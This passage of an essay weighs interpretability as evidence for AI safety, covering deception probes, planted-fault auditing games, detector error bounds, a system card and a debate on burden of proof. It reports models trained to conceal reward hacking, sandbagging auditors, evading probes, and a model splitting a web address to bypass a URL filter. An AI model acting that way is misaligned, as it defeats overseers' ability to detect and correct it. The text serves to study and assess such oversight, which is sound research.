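| Pattern to learned concept | Pythia, up to 6.9 billion parameters; Gemma-2-2B | Random networks and partly random SAEs earned similar scores | Trained networks had more varied features in later layers |
| Pattern to effect | Claude models; colour questions, a blackmail scenario | Only one of several lookalike features steered the model | Connections to later features predicted a new effect |
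| Effect to mechanism | Tiny logic networks; GPT-2 small; models of 7–8 billion parameters | Many circuits fitted; analysts' choices changed the answer; eight heads failed to transfer an operation | About a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight in circuit tracing |
| Finding to practical use | Gemma 2 9B; 113 classification tasks, harmful intent | SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones | SAEs exposed faults in datasets; steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5 testable |

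These studies can't be used to estimate a general failure rate, because the researchers picked cases where they expected trouble or, in the successes, reported what worked. The inference from a good description score to a learned concept is the least reliable. It fails even when every description is correct, so researchers should stop making it without further evidence. The inference to an effect succeeds often enough to be worth trying, and checking it takes little work. Birardi and Paulo's state swaps worked for most pairs of states but failed for several.

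Claims to have found *the* mechanism held up poorly wherever researchers searched hard for rival explanations, but the hardest searches so far have been in toy networks and GPT-2. That leaves open whether today's largest models, which have far more to do with each neuron, allow as many rivals. The claims about mechanism that held up best were narrow, and researchers had used them to predict the result of an intervention before trying it.

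## What it takes to get from a finding to a safety guarantee

Suppose researchers find a feature for deception in a model, and its developer wants to tell customers, "This model will not deceive us." A monitor for that feature can't quite support this claim, because it can only react once the model has begun to deceive. The closest claim it could support is that no deception will get past the developer, and even that requires five premises.

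1. **Meaning.** The feature stands for the model deceiving somebody, and not for something that often accompanies deception.
2. **Sensitivity.** The feature is active whenever the model deceives in the ways researchers know about.
3. **No other routes.** The model has no way to deceive that bypasses the feature.
4. **Stability.** All this remains true on new inputs and after further training.
5. **Response.** Whoever reads the signal understands it and acts on it in time.

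Doubts about the premises add up quickly. A developer who is 90% confident in each premise, given those before it, can be only 59% confident that all five hold ($0.9^5$). To be 99% confident in the whole argument, she needs to be about 99.8% confident in each.

### Evidence for each premise

To establish what the feature means, researchers need cases that separate deceiving from talking about deceit. A model that writes dialogue for a con artist mentions lies but doesn't deceive the user who asked for the scene. A model that hides a failed test from the user in its summary deceives without mentioning lies. If the feature represents deceiving, it should be inactive for the dialogue and active for the summary, and suppressing it should make the summary honest.

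Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that gives a false answer may be mistaken or playing a role rather than deceiving. Without reliable labels, researchers can't measure how often a detector is wrong. Smith et al. consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

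The evidence on sensitivity suggests that looking for a single deception feature may be a mistake. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one. Using a single probe for every type of deception improved AUC by only 0.032. Picking the best probe for each type with hindsight improved it by 0.108, and experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knew which type to expect could get this gain without hindsight. They therefore advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they fear and build a probe for each. This advice is sensible, but a developer who follows it can no longer claim to detect deception in general.

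To rule out other routes to deception, researchers can suppress the feature and then try hard to make the model deceive anyway. Each failed attempt is some evidence that no other route exists, but only for the kinds of deception they tried. They have reason for caution, because on the Dallas prompt Claude reached "Austin" by a shortcut as well as through Texas.

Stability calls for testing the detector on material its makers have never seen, preferably chosen by people who want to break it, and testing it again after each round of training. *Necessary, not sufficient*, an essay based on a course debate, warns that a capable model could learn to do the same computation in a part of its activations that nobody monitors. This would happen only if something rewarded evasion, such as training that penalised the model whenever a probe fired. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5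 reports that the company never used probe scores as a direct training signal, though it sometimes fixed training problems that the probes had revealed. This avoids the most obvious pressure to evade, but some may remain, because repeated fixes could favour versions of the model that the probes don't flag.

The premise about response can fail because an investigator can have the right evidence and miss its meaning. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator access to SAE features from a model trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases. One of the features that came up was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the fault, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the cheating.

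### Coverage, testing and base rates

Some of these premises can be put into numbers. For coverage, take Amodei's 2025 figures of 30 million features found and perhaps a billion concepts in all:

$$\frac{30 \text{ million}}{1 \text{ billion}} = 3\%$$

The billion is a guess, so the true share could be well above or below 3%. That share also isn't the same as the chance that Anthropic had found the features for deception, because deceit is a common subject in human writing and SAEs find common features more easily than rare ones, as Korznikov and colleagues saw with artificial data.

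The figure is more useful for showing why it is easier to find deception than to rule it out. Imagine that a model could deceive through any of 23 features, and that a dictionary contains a random 3% of the model's features. The chance that the dictionary contains at least one of the 23 is

$$1 - 0.97^{23} \approx 50\%,$$

while the chance that it contains all of them is $0.03^{23}$, or about 1 in $10^{35}$. Even a dictionary with 97% of the model's features would have all 23 only half the time. A small dictionary can therefore be good for catching a model in the act and nearly useless for clearing it.

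A developer could skip the catalogue and simply test the detector. Suppose she tries it on 30 models with planted faults and it catches all 30. If it misses a share $m$ of such faults, and the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-m)^{30}$. The 95% upper bound on $m$ is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only one time in twenty:

$$(1-m)^{30} = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%.$$

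A detector that catches all 30 faults in a test may still miss nearly one fault in ten. To bring this upper bound on the miss rate down to 1%, the developer would need 299 faults without a miss, and to bring it down to 0.1%, 2,995. A single miss among the original 30 would raise the bound to about 15%.

The bound applies only to faults like the ones she planted. If all 30 models had learned to flatter users, she would learn little about whether the detector can catch a model that sabotages code. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 faults, each planted in four ways. If a detector caught all 56, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 5% if each model counted as a separate test, but 19% if each fault counted as one test.

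Even known error rates don't say what an alarm means, because this also depends on how common faults are. Suppose that 1% of models are faulty, and that a test catches 95% of faulty models and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound ones. In 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty models | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound models | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
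| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

About half of the alarms (99 of 194) are false. A developer should still take each alarm seriously, since it raises the chance of a fault from 1% to 49%. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.05% (5 in 9,806).

The 0.05% risk is low mainly because faults were rare to begin with. If 20% of models were faulty, a clean result from the same test would leave a risk of about 1.2%. The 0.05% also depends on the test's 95% detection rate, which the developer knows only for faults like those she has tested. The test might flag models with an unfamiliar kind of fault no more often than it flags sound models, which is 1% of the time. A clean result would then not change the risk of that fault.

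### Blind tests on models with planted faults

Researchers have tried to measure detection by hiding a fault in a model and asking others to find it. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how its work was scored, and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

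Amodei says that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools. But the game also introduced the trick of having a model write the user's next message instead of its own, which needs no access to the model's activations. A model trained to conceal information as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. The result shows that interpretability can help people find a real, concealed fault, but not that they would have failed without it, and one fault is far too few to estimate a miss rate.

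The game also had no harmless models built to look suspicious, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included such models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. Their red team produced five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with distracting habits, such as piling up double negatives. In 160 person-hours, the blue team classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models.

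Deception probes did respond to one of the sandbaggers across many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues judge them much more effective than reading transcripts or trying different prompts. But the probes also reacted to the distracting habits, and the blue team found it hard to know when to trust them. In a further phase, the blue team could train the models, and it got two of the five right. The game was deliberately harsh because the red team designed its models to defeat the blue team. Faults that arise by accident may be easier to spot. Taylor and colleagues also point out that ten models, including those from a practice round, and one blue team can't support any statistical guarantee.

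Games with human players are slow and can't be repeated once the players know the answer. AuditBench instead uses an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. The agent investigates 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with faults such as flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, or a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. It makes ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeds if any of them is right.

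The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, and it didn't use the target's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target, and steering the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3% because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

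Interpretability tools helped on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned their fault from documents describing it and then received a milder form of training against confessing. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher form of training, the same tools made the agent slightly worse. A developer who had tested her tools only on the easy models would have overestimated them.

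AuditBench compares tools well, but it can't provide the figures for a base-rate calculation. All 56 models are faulty, so it can't measure a false-alarm rate, and allowing ten guesses per run is generous. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also learn more from the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to need less help with their tools as the agents improve.

A planted fault may also differ from a natural one. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied what else changes when researchers plant a fault. They took 80 small models that other researchers had trained to answer yes or no by a secret rule, such as when to buy a car, and used a gentler method to retrain each on its own rule. The original training had weakened the models' general ability to chat and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from an ordinary model's.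 Retraining repaired much of this damage.

Wang and colleagues then measured how well interpretability tools helped an agent recover the secret rule. The logit lens, which reads word predictions from a model's middle layers, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another set of 19 models, its success also rose with the models' general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Tests on damaged models may therefore make this tool look worse than it is.

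Planted-fault tests can also err in the other direction. Wang and colleagues found that training on documents about a fault can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, which would make a tool look better than it is. Because the errors go both ways, no single adjustment can correct for them. The safest conclusion to draw from a planted-fault test is how tools rank on models built that way, and even the ranking changed between the easy and hard targets in AuditBench.

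### A proof for a very small model

Tests only sample a model's behaviour, whereas a proof can cover every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such guarantees for transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer and one attention head, and the dimensions in the paper imply 8,320 parameters, compared with 70 billion for the models in AuditBench.

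They first worked out how the models do the task. The attention head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. They then looked for a number $b$ and a proof that the model's average accuracy is at least that high:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t) \sim D}\left[f(l, M(t))\right] \ge b.$$

Here $t$ is a sequence of four numbers, $l$ is the right answer, $M(t)$ is the model's output, and $f$ is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. $D$ gives every sequence the same probability.

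One way to prove a bound on accuracy is to run the model on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this approach. Understanding the mechanism allows a shorter proof, because it shows which groups of inputs the model treats alike. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models, and the bounds got weaker as the proofs got shorter.

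| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Analyse the model's separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Simplify further, with cruder limits on error | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

Bounds fall because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. For example, the head's attention depends very slightly on the order of the numbers. When Gross and colleagues deleted this dependence, average accuracy hardly changed (from 99.92% to 99.93%), so a researcher running an ordinary ablation study would ignore it. To ignore it in a proof, the researcher would have to show that it never matters. In the worst case, several small effects like this could all push the answer in the wrong direction, and Gross and colleagues identify this build-up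 of unexplained error as a key obstacle. It would presumably be much worse in a model with dozens of layers.

Even the 95.31% bound guarantees only average accuracy. The model could still be wrong on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and the bound doesn't identify which ones. The method also needs a formal definition of success. "Output the largest number" is easy to write as a formula, but there is no agreed formula for what counts as deceiving a customer.

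Later work has partly repurposed such proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) groups this research with papers by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and describes how to turn an explanation into a program that computes a worst-case bound. A more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. This gives researchers a strict way to rank rival explanations of the same circuit, but a good score doesn't make a large model safe.

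### Nanda's argument for interpretability as one layer

Even if proofs are out of reach for large models and tests leave wide margins, interpretability might still be the best protection available. A common argument holds that developers have to look inside a model because a clever deceptive AI can say whatever they want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. In May 2025, Neel Nanda argued that this doesn't make interpretability a route to highly reliable safeguards, though he had once believed it did. He first replied to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then corrected his framing when he noticed that Amodei's essay doesn't quite say that.

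Nanda accepts that a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence about its aims, but thinks the argument holds interpretability to a lower standard. Researchers don't know how a large model really works, so they can't check their explanations against the truth. Their tools miss things, and a model seems to have a long tail of messy special cases alongside its tidy structures. A model might also learn to hide its reasoning from the tools. Above all, he doubts that anyone could prove a negative, and asks whether understanding 90% or even 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception. He suggests, loosely, that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If the requirement were a miss rate below 0.1%, a developer relying on tests alone would have to catch all of the 2,995 planted faults.

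He still wants developers to use interpretability, as one layer of protection among several. A probe takes very little compute to run, so it can screen everything a model writes and pass suspicious cases to a slower check. Suppose a model sends a million messages a day, 100 of them deceptive, and the probe has the same error rates as the test above. It would flag 95 deceptive messages and 9,999 innocent ones. If a second model checked the flagged messages with the same error rates, and its errors were unrelated to the probe's, it would pass on about 90 deceptive messages and 100 innocent ones, few enough for a small team to read in a day.

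This arrangement cuts false alarms but lets a few more deceptive messages through. To cut misses, the developer has to run both checks on every message and act if either raises an alarm, which would reduce the expected misses from 5 in 100 to 0.25 in 100. Both calculations hold only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. If the probe and the reader miss the same messages, running both checks catches no more than running one.

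The auditing studies give mixed evidence about this. In the sandbagging game, probes detected a signal that transcripts and prompts hadn't revealed, which is what an additional layer should do. In AuditBench, SAEs helped the agent find one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them, but two tools that used no activations helped it do so in 15. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent find the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers.

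One reply is that other methods need interpretability. The opposing team in the *Necessary, not sufficient* debate argued that behavioural tests can't distinguish a safe model from one that hasn't yet had a reason to misbehave, and that only inspecting its internals can. Amodei makes a similar point when he compares questioning a model about deception to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. This is a good argument for funding interpretability, but it doesn't answer Nanda, because it doesn't show that the available tools for inspecting internals can settle what behaviour leaves open.

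A more direct reply is that the tools will improve. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years. Nanda is pessimistic about the foreseeable path of human research, but he declines to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. Someone could therefore accept his argument about present methods and still share much of Amodei's hope, though that hope is no reason to rely on a clean scan now.

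### Interpretability evidence in a 2026 system card

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, the document reporting the company's tests of the model, describes an unusually large use of interpretability. Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and other concerns on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. An AI pipeline sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and staff read the most worrying ones. Another AI investigator then examined concerning transcripts with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions.

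In one test, the model had instructions not to use the internet, and a filter had blocked its first attempt. It wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into pieces that the filter wouldn't detect. The NLA described the model's activations at that point as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". In another case, someone asked about an image that was missing from the conversation. The model described the image in detail, while the NLA repeatedly described the model as making things up.

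The NLA adds little to the case of the blocked address, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason for cutting up an address like that. It matters much more for the missing image, where the model might have been confused rather than dishonest. The behaviour is consistent with both, so the accusation of dishonesty depends on a tool whose output is sometimes made up.

In the body of the card, Anthropic warns that "NLAs can hallucinate" and doesn't treat the descriptions as reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. It explains that the descriptions alone show that the model associates its situation with a concept, but not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. On the claim scale, this is evidence of a pattern.

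The executive summary makes a stronger claim, reporting that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. Most readers would take this as a claim about mechanism, in which the model recognises a rule and breaks it anyway. The list of key findings qualifies the same claim with "in some cases", which the summary omits.

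| Finding about Mythos 5 | Evidence | Grade of the wording | Grade of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive | NLA descriptions of concerning transcripts | Mechanism | Pattern |
| It gave up a search partly because it wrongly associated the task with running out of tokens | NLA descriptions of one transcript | Mechanism, with "suggests" | Pattern |
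| Thoughts about being graded affect how it describes its compliance | Steering against those thoughts | Effect | Effect |
| Awareness of being tested is unlikely to hide extreme misbehaviour in settings like those tested | Steering that awareness down didn't change behaviour dramatically | Reliable detection, hedged | Effect |

The steering results are the better evidence because Anthropic intervened on the model and observed what followed. They support the conclusion about hidden misbehaviour only if steering removed enough of the model's awareness to reveal any difference. In the search example, the model stopped after one tool call with 2.43 million tokens left. A stronger test would be to suppress its supposed worry about tokens and see whether it kept searching.

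*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more explicit scale that Anthropic used in its November card for Mythos 5.2. An AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readouts connect a state, such as suspecting a test, to a concrete choice. For suspecting a test, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A published threshold improves on the word "aware" because readers can see what counts. But the definition requires the suspicion to "shape a substantive choice", which is a causal claim, and a judge who reads descriptions can't observe a cause. Relatedly, the blogger's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changes what the model does.

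None of this amounts to a guarantee, and Anthropic doesn't present it as one. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade a model's behaviour unnoticed. It gives four supporting claims, about earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment, and judges that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Interpretability contributes to the alignment assessment, along with behavioural tests and outside evaluations. Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they could fail independently, but a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine more than one at once. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

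## Who has to prove what

Anthropic judges that severe misalignment is very unlikely to go unnoticed. A reader who doubts this could ask the company for more evidence, and Anthropic could reply by asking the reader to point to a misaligned model. Both requests sound reasonable, but the discussion will stall until the two sides agree on which of them has to support its claim.

### Burden, standard and presumption

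The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst drew up ten rules for discussions that aim to resolve a disagreement on its merits. Their burden-of-proof rule, reproduced in *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments*, requires anyone who takes a standpoint to give reasons for it when the other side asks. *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (van Eemeren et al., 2009) gives the example of a Mr Geertsma, quoted in a Dutch newspaper in 1981, who alleged that something must have cost a fortune and that the money had to come from somewhere. He said he couldn't prove it and that finding out wasn't his responsibility, but it was his responsibility because he had made the allegation.

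Someone who only expresses doubt has much less to prove. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001), in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*, hold that critical questions carry no burden of proof, however serious they are. A critic can ask "How do you know this probe works on new kinds of lies?" without defending anything. If she says "This probe doesn't work on new kinds of lies", she has taken a standpoint, and both sides now have something to defend. They therefore count it as a foul to present a negative standpoint as mere doubt, or to treat somebody's doubt as a negative standpoint and demand proof of it.

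Doubters still have some obligations. Van Laar and Krabbe, who study critics' responsibilities, point out that people can object to even a simple expression of doubt as unclear or inappropriate. If a critic says only "I'm not convinced", it seems fair to ask which part of the claim she doubts.

The burden of proof determines who has to argue, and the standard of proof determines how strong the argument has to be. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, combines the two, but keeping them apart helps because the same person can face different standards at different times. He lists three standards from the law: the preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts use the strictest one because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go.

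A presumption is a claim that people may treat as true until somebody gives a good reason not to. For example, the law may presume a person dead after an unexplained absence of more than seven years, but evidence that the person is alive ends the presumption. *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) describes presumption as a status that shifts the burden of proof when it is attached to a claim.

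The nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately thought there was a presumption in favour of existing institutions, so anyone who wants a change has to justify it. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser object that people often disagree about what the status quo is. A company that releases a new model every few months may see the next release as part of the status quo, while its critics see the status quo as a world without that model. The two sides can't use Whately's presumption to decide which of them has to argue its case first.

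### Arguing from a lack of evidence

In an argument from ignorance, someone concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. Logic books traditionally call this a fallacy, but Walton gives several cases where it is reasonable.

In one example, the FBI thoroughly investigates whether Bob is a Soviet spy and finds nothing. An investigating commission can reasonably conclude, for the time being, that he isn't one. In another, a customer says that a dry cleaner lost her dress, but she has no receipt and the cleaner's books don't mention it. The judge rules for the cleaner because the customer had to prove that she left the dress there. She couldn't have won by arguing that the cleaner had failed to prove she didn't.

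Walton's third case is about safety. Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were, although he has no evidence that it is, because caution takes little effort and carelessness could kill somebody. The FBI's failure to find anything is informative, because a thorough investigation would probably have turned something up, whereas Larry has learned nothing about the gun.

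A developer who says "We looked for deception and found none" is arguing like the commission, and her argument is only as strong as her search. The error-rate calculations for planted faults show how strongly a clean result supports her claim. If nobody has looked, she can't conclude anything about the model from the lack of evidence.

A regulator who treats an untested model as dangerous is arguing like Larry. His argument justifies caution but not the belief that the model is dangerous, just as Larry has no grounds for telling a friend that the gun is loaded. *Presumptions, and How They Relate to Arguments from Ignorance* (2019) makes the related argument, against Walton, that presumptions and arguments from ignorance aren't closely connected in general, and are connected at best in practical cases.

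*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) describes the view that courts can use arguments from ignorance fairly because everyone knows the standard of proof before the trial starts. Interpretability has no such agreed standards. A funder and a regulator can read the same paper, apply different standards without saying so, and disagree about whether it proved its claim.

### How the burden depends on the decision

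A simple calculation shows why different decisions need different standards. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain $G$ if the claim is true and a loss $L$ if it is false, and that the claim has probability $p$. Acting pays on average if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

If a successful research project would bring a net gain of 99 times its cost, a 1% chance of success is enough to justify funding it. If releasing an unsafe model would do 999 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good, the developer has to be more than 99.9% sure that the model is safe. Nobody can estimate real gains and losses this precisely, but the standard of proof can be far higher for a release than for a grant.

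| Question | Who has the burden | What would meet it | What to do without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this idea worth exploring? | The researcher who wants time or money | A reason to expect informative results, and a way to notice failure | Fund something else |
| Is this how the model does the task? | Whoever claims the mechanism | Evidence against rival explanations | Claim only an effect |
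| Is this tool useful? | Whoever recommends it | A fair comparison with simpler methods | Use the simpler method |
| Is this powerful model safe to release? | The developer | A safety case for the intended use | Don't release it |
| Will this approach never work? | The critic who says so | An argument that also covers future methods | Leave the question open |

A researcher who only wants to explore an idea has little to prove. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue from December 2023, one participant says that research doesn't need a carefully worked-out path to impact, but should have either some way to be tested against reality, such as a task on which it can improve, or a clear argument that it will eventually be useful. That standard is a sensible minimum. Even people who would rather wait have a reason to want some exploration. In *Assessing skeptical views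 of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts says that if he held the "wait and see" view, he would hope somebody else was willing to bet the other way.

A researcher who claims to have found a mechanism needs evidence against rival explanations and must say how much of the behaviour her explanation covers. The dialogue's participants guess that replacing a model's induction heads with a short program that did nothing but induction would recover only 10–20% of the performance lost by removing what the heads contribute. The heads do perform induction, but by this estimate that description leaves out most of their contribution.

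The participants disagree about how complete an explanation has to be. One suggests about 99% for a large model, because by his rough estimate an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. The abilities that make GPT-4 more dangerous than its predecessor could all be in the missing 2%. Another replies that the important differences probably lie in a few crucial places, so researchers could study those directly. That would be enough to understand a particular ability, but not to rule out every hidden danger.

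A researcher who claims that a tool is useful has to compare it with simpler methods, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with SAE probes. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such comparisons select for work that beats a benchmark rather than work that produces understanding. This is a danger if funders use benchmarks to decide what is worth exploring. But anyone who recommends the tool to a hospital still has to make the comparison, because the hospital wants whichever method works best. The December 2023 dialogue suggests a compromise that one participant calls "industrial policy": funders support promising methods before they are competitive, but still care how the final comparison turns out.

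To release a powerful model, a developer needs a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer should have the burden of proof partly because releasing a model to the public amounts to claiming that it is safe enough. She also has the model's weights and training records, while an outsider may have only a chat window. And other people would suffer much of the harm if she were wrong.

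Walton's principle for doctors supports the same conclusion. In an emergency, a doctor who is unsure whether a patient's life is in danger should presume that it is, provided that the burden of acting on this presumption is acceptable. Writing a long safety case for a tiny model that sorts holiday photographs would be too great a burden. A safety case also can't require proof that nothing will ever go wrong, because no developer could supply it for any large model.

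### Evidence quoted under the wrong standard

Suppose a researcher tests a deception probe and becomes 90% confident that it works on the kinds of lies a chatbot tells. That is ample reason to fund more research. A year later, a manager cites her paper at a meeting about releasing a model that could do enormous damage by deceiving people. The manager quotes the paper accurately, but 90% confidence isn't nearly enough for this decision.

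The mistake resembles equivocation because each step looks sound by itself and the listener doesn't notice that something has changed. But someone who equivocates uses one expression to make two claims, whereas the manager makes one claim and applies it to a decision with a higher standard of proof. Everyone at the meeting could agree on a definition of "deception" and still make this mistake. They need to ask whether the researcher was as sure as the decision requires.

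A shift in the standard of proof becomes equivocation in the strict sense when the argument depends on a word such as "shown" or "established". In "Researchers have shown that the probe works, and we can rely on what researchers have shown", the first "shown" refers to the standard for a research paper and the second to the standard for a release. Courts avoid this mistake by keeping their standards separate, so a criminal court cannot imprison a man because a civil court found that he probably caused a death.

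### The exchange of August 2023

On 17 August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He had started by criticising Neel Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce the risks of AI, then broadened his criticism. His main claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

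Segerie gave most attention to detecting deception. He cited safety researcher Evan Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offer a defence against deceptive models, and judged that the field had reached level two. He also borrowed Hubinger's point that a deceptive model needn't be thinking about deception when researchers inspect it, just as a robot that cleans a factory needn't have plans for a jungle. Segerie added that researchers usually discover surprising behaviour by watching models and only afterwards explain it with interpretability. He thought many people in the field should work on other things, such as tests for dangerous abilities or technical research to support regulation.

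The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo disagreed strongly in the comments. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because people can't imagine what a breakthrough will make possible until it happens. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He called interpretability "our clear best bet" for a principled understanding of deep learning and thought this was enough to recommend it, but he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

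Segerie replied that this "proves too much", and that he saw no way to judge a research direction except by examining the specific arguments for it. Ngo answered in the thread under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that people should look for deep problems, fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality, and that interpretability offered all three.

Stephen Casper, who had written a series of posts criticising interpretability research, then said that Ngo's comment and similar arguments seemed to him like a "motte and bailey". He wrote that everyone agrees it would be great to understand neural networks better, but that the best current research didn't seem to be achieving this in a way that would help safety soon. He thought Ngo had talked past Segerie's points.

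Ngo replied that he wished Segerie had been more careful about his claims, and called the post a "mishmash of sensible arguments, totally unjustified assertions, and weird strawmen". He particularly objected to arguments of the form "I don't see how X", since nobody sees how to do X until somebody invents a way. Casper found the reply reasonable, though it still worried him that people had been saying similar things for more than seven years without successes to match the effort.

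### Whether Casper's charge holds

Casper's charge fails the five-part test. Ngo is responsible for his own comment, but not for the "similar arguments" of people Casper didn't name. Casper quoted neither of the two claims. His paraphrase of the modest one is fair, but the bold one, that current research will soon make AI safer, isn't in Ngo's comment. Ngo did want readers to accept a further conclusion, that interpretability is worth pursuing, but he based it on the value of understanding, not on any promise of early results. He also didn't retreat to a weaker claim when Casper challenged him and later return to a stronger one.

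Casper was right that Segerie and Ngo were talking past each other. Segerie asked whether interpretability reduces risk better than the alternatives, and Ngo answered that it is worth exploring. Ngo openly changed the question because he thought Segerie was applying the wrong standard to a young science. They could have made more progress by first settling whether they were discussing all interpretability research or the share of safety researchers who should work on it. They partly agreed about that share.

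Another commenter objected more precisely, quoting Ngo's statement that the way to get safety by design is "understanding what's going on inside the neural networks". He called this equivocation because only some facts about a network's insides matter for safety, and mechanistic interpretability supplies only certain kinds of explanation. As a comparison, he said physicists could learn how superconductors work and still fail for decades to design one that is cheap to make.

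The commenter had found a gap in Ngo's argument. If "understanding" means whatever knowledge designers need to make a network safe, Ngo's sentence is almost true by definition, but it gives no reason to favor interpretability in particular. If it means the explanations that interpretability produces, the sentence needs support. Ngo could have filled the gap by giving reasons to expect these explanations to lead to the knowledge designers need. His remarks about deep problems and rapid feedback are a start, but they only give reasons to expect discoveries, without showing that those discoveries would lead to safe designs.

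### What each side had to defend

Segerie took on a heavy burden of proof and met part of it. He answered all twenty of Nanda's theories, and *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* records the public debate in September 2023 in which he defended his post against the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq. But he also claimed that other work was better, and said in the post that he wouldn't argue much for it. He suggested, for instance, that two makers of educational videos had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. When Ngo pressed him, he agreed that he hadn't made the positive case for governance and coordination work.

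He also wrote at the top of the post that he had "erred on the side of making claims that were too strong" so that readers could disagree and start a discussion. This was candid, but it leaves readers to work out which claims he would defend, a task that was his under van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rule.

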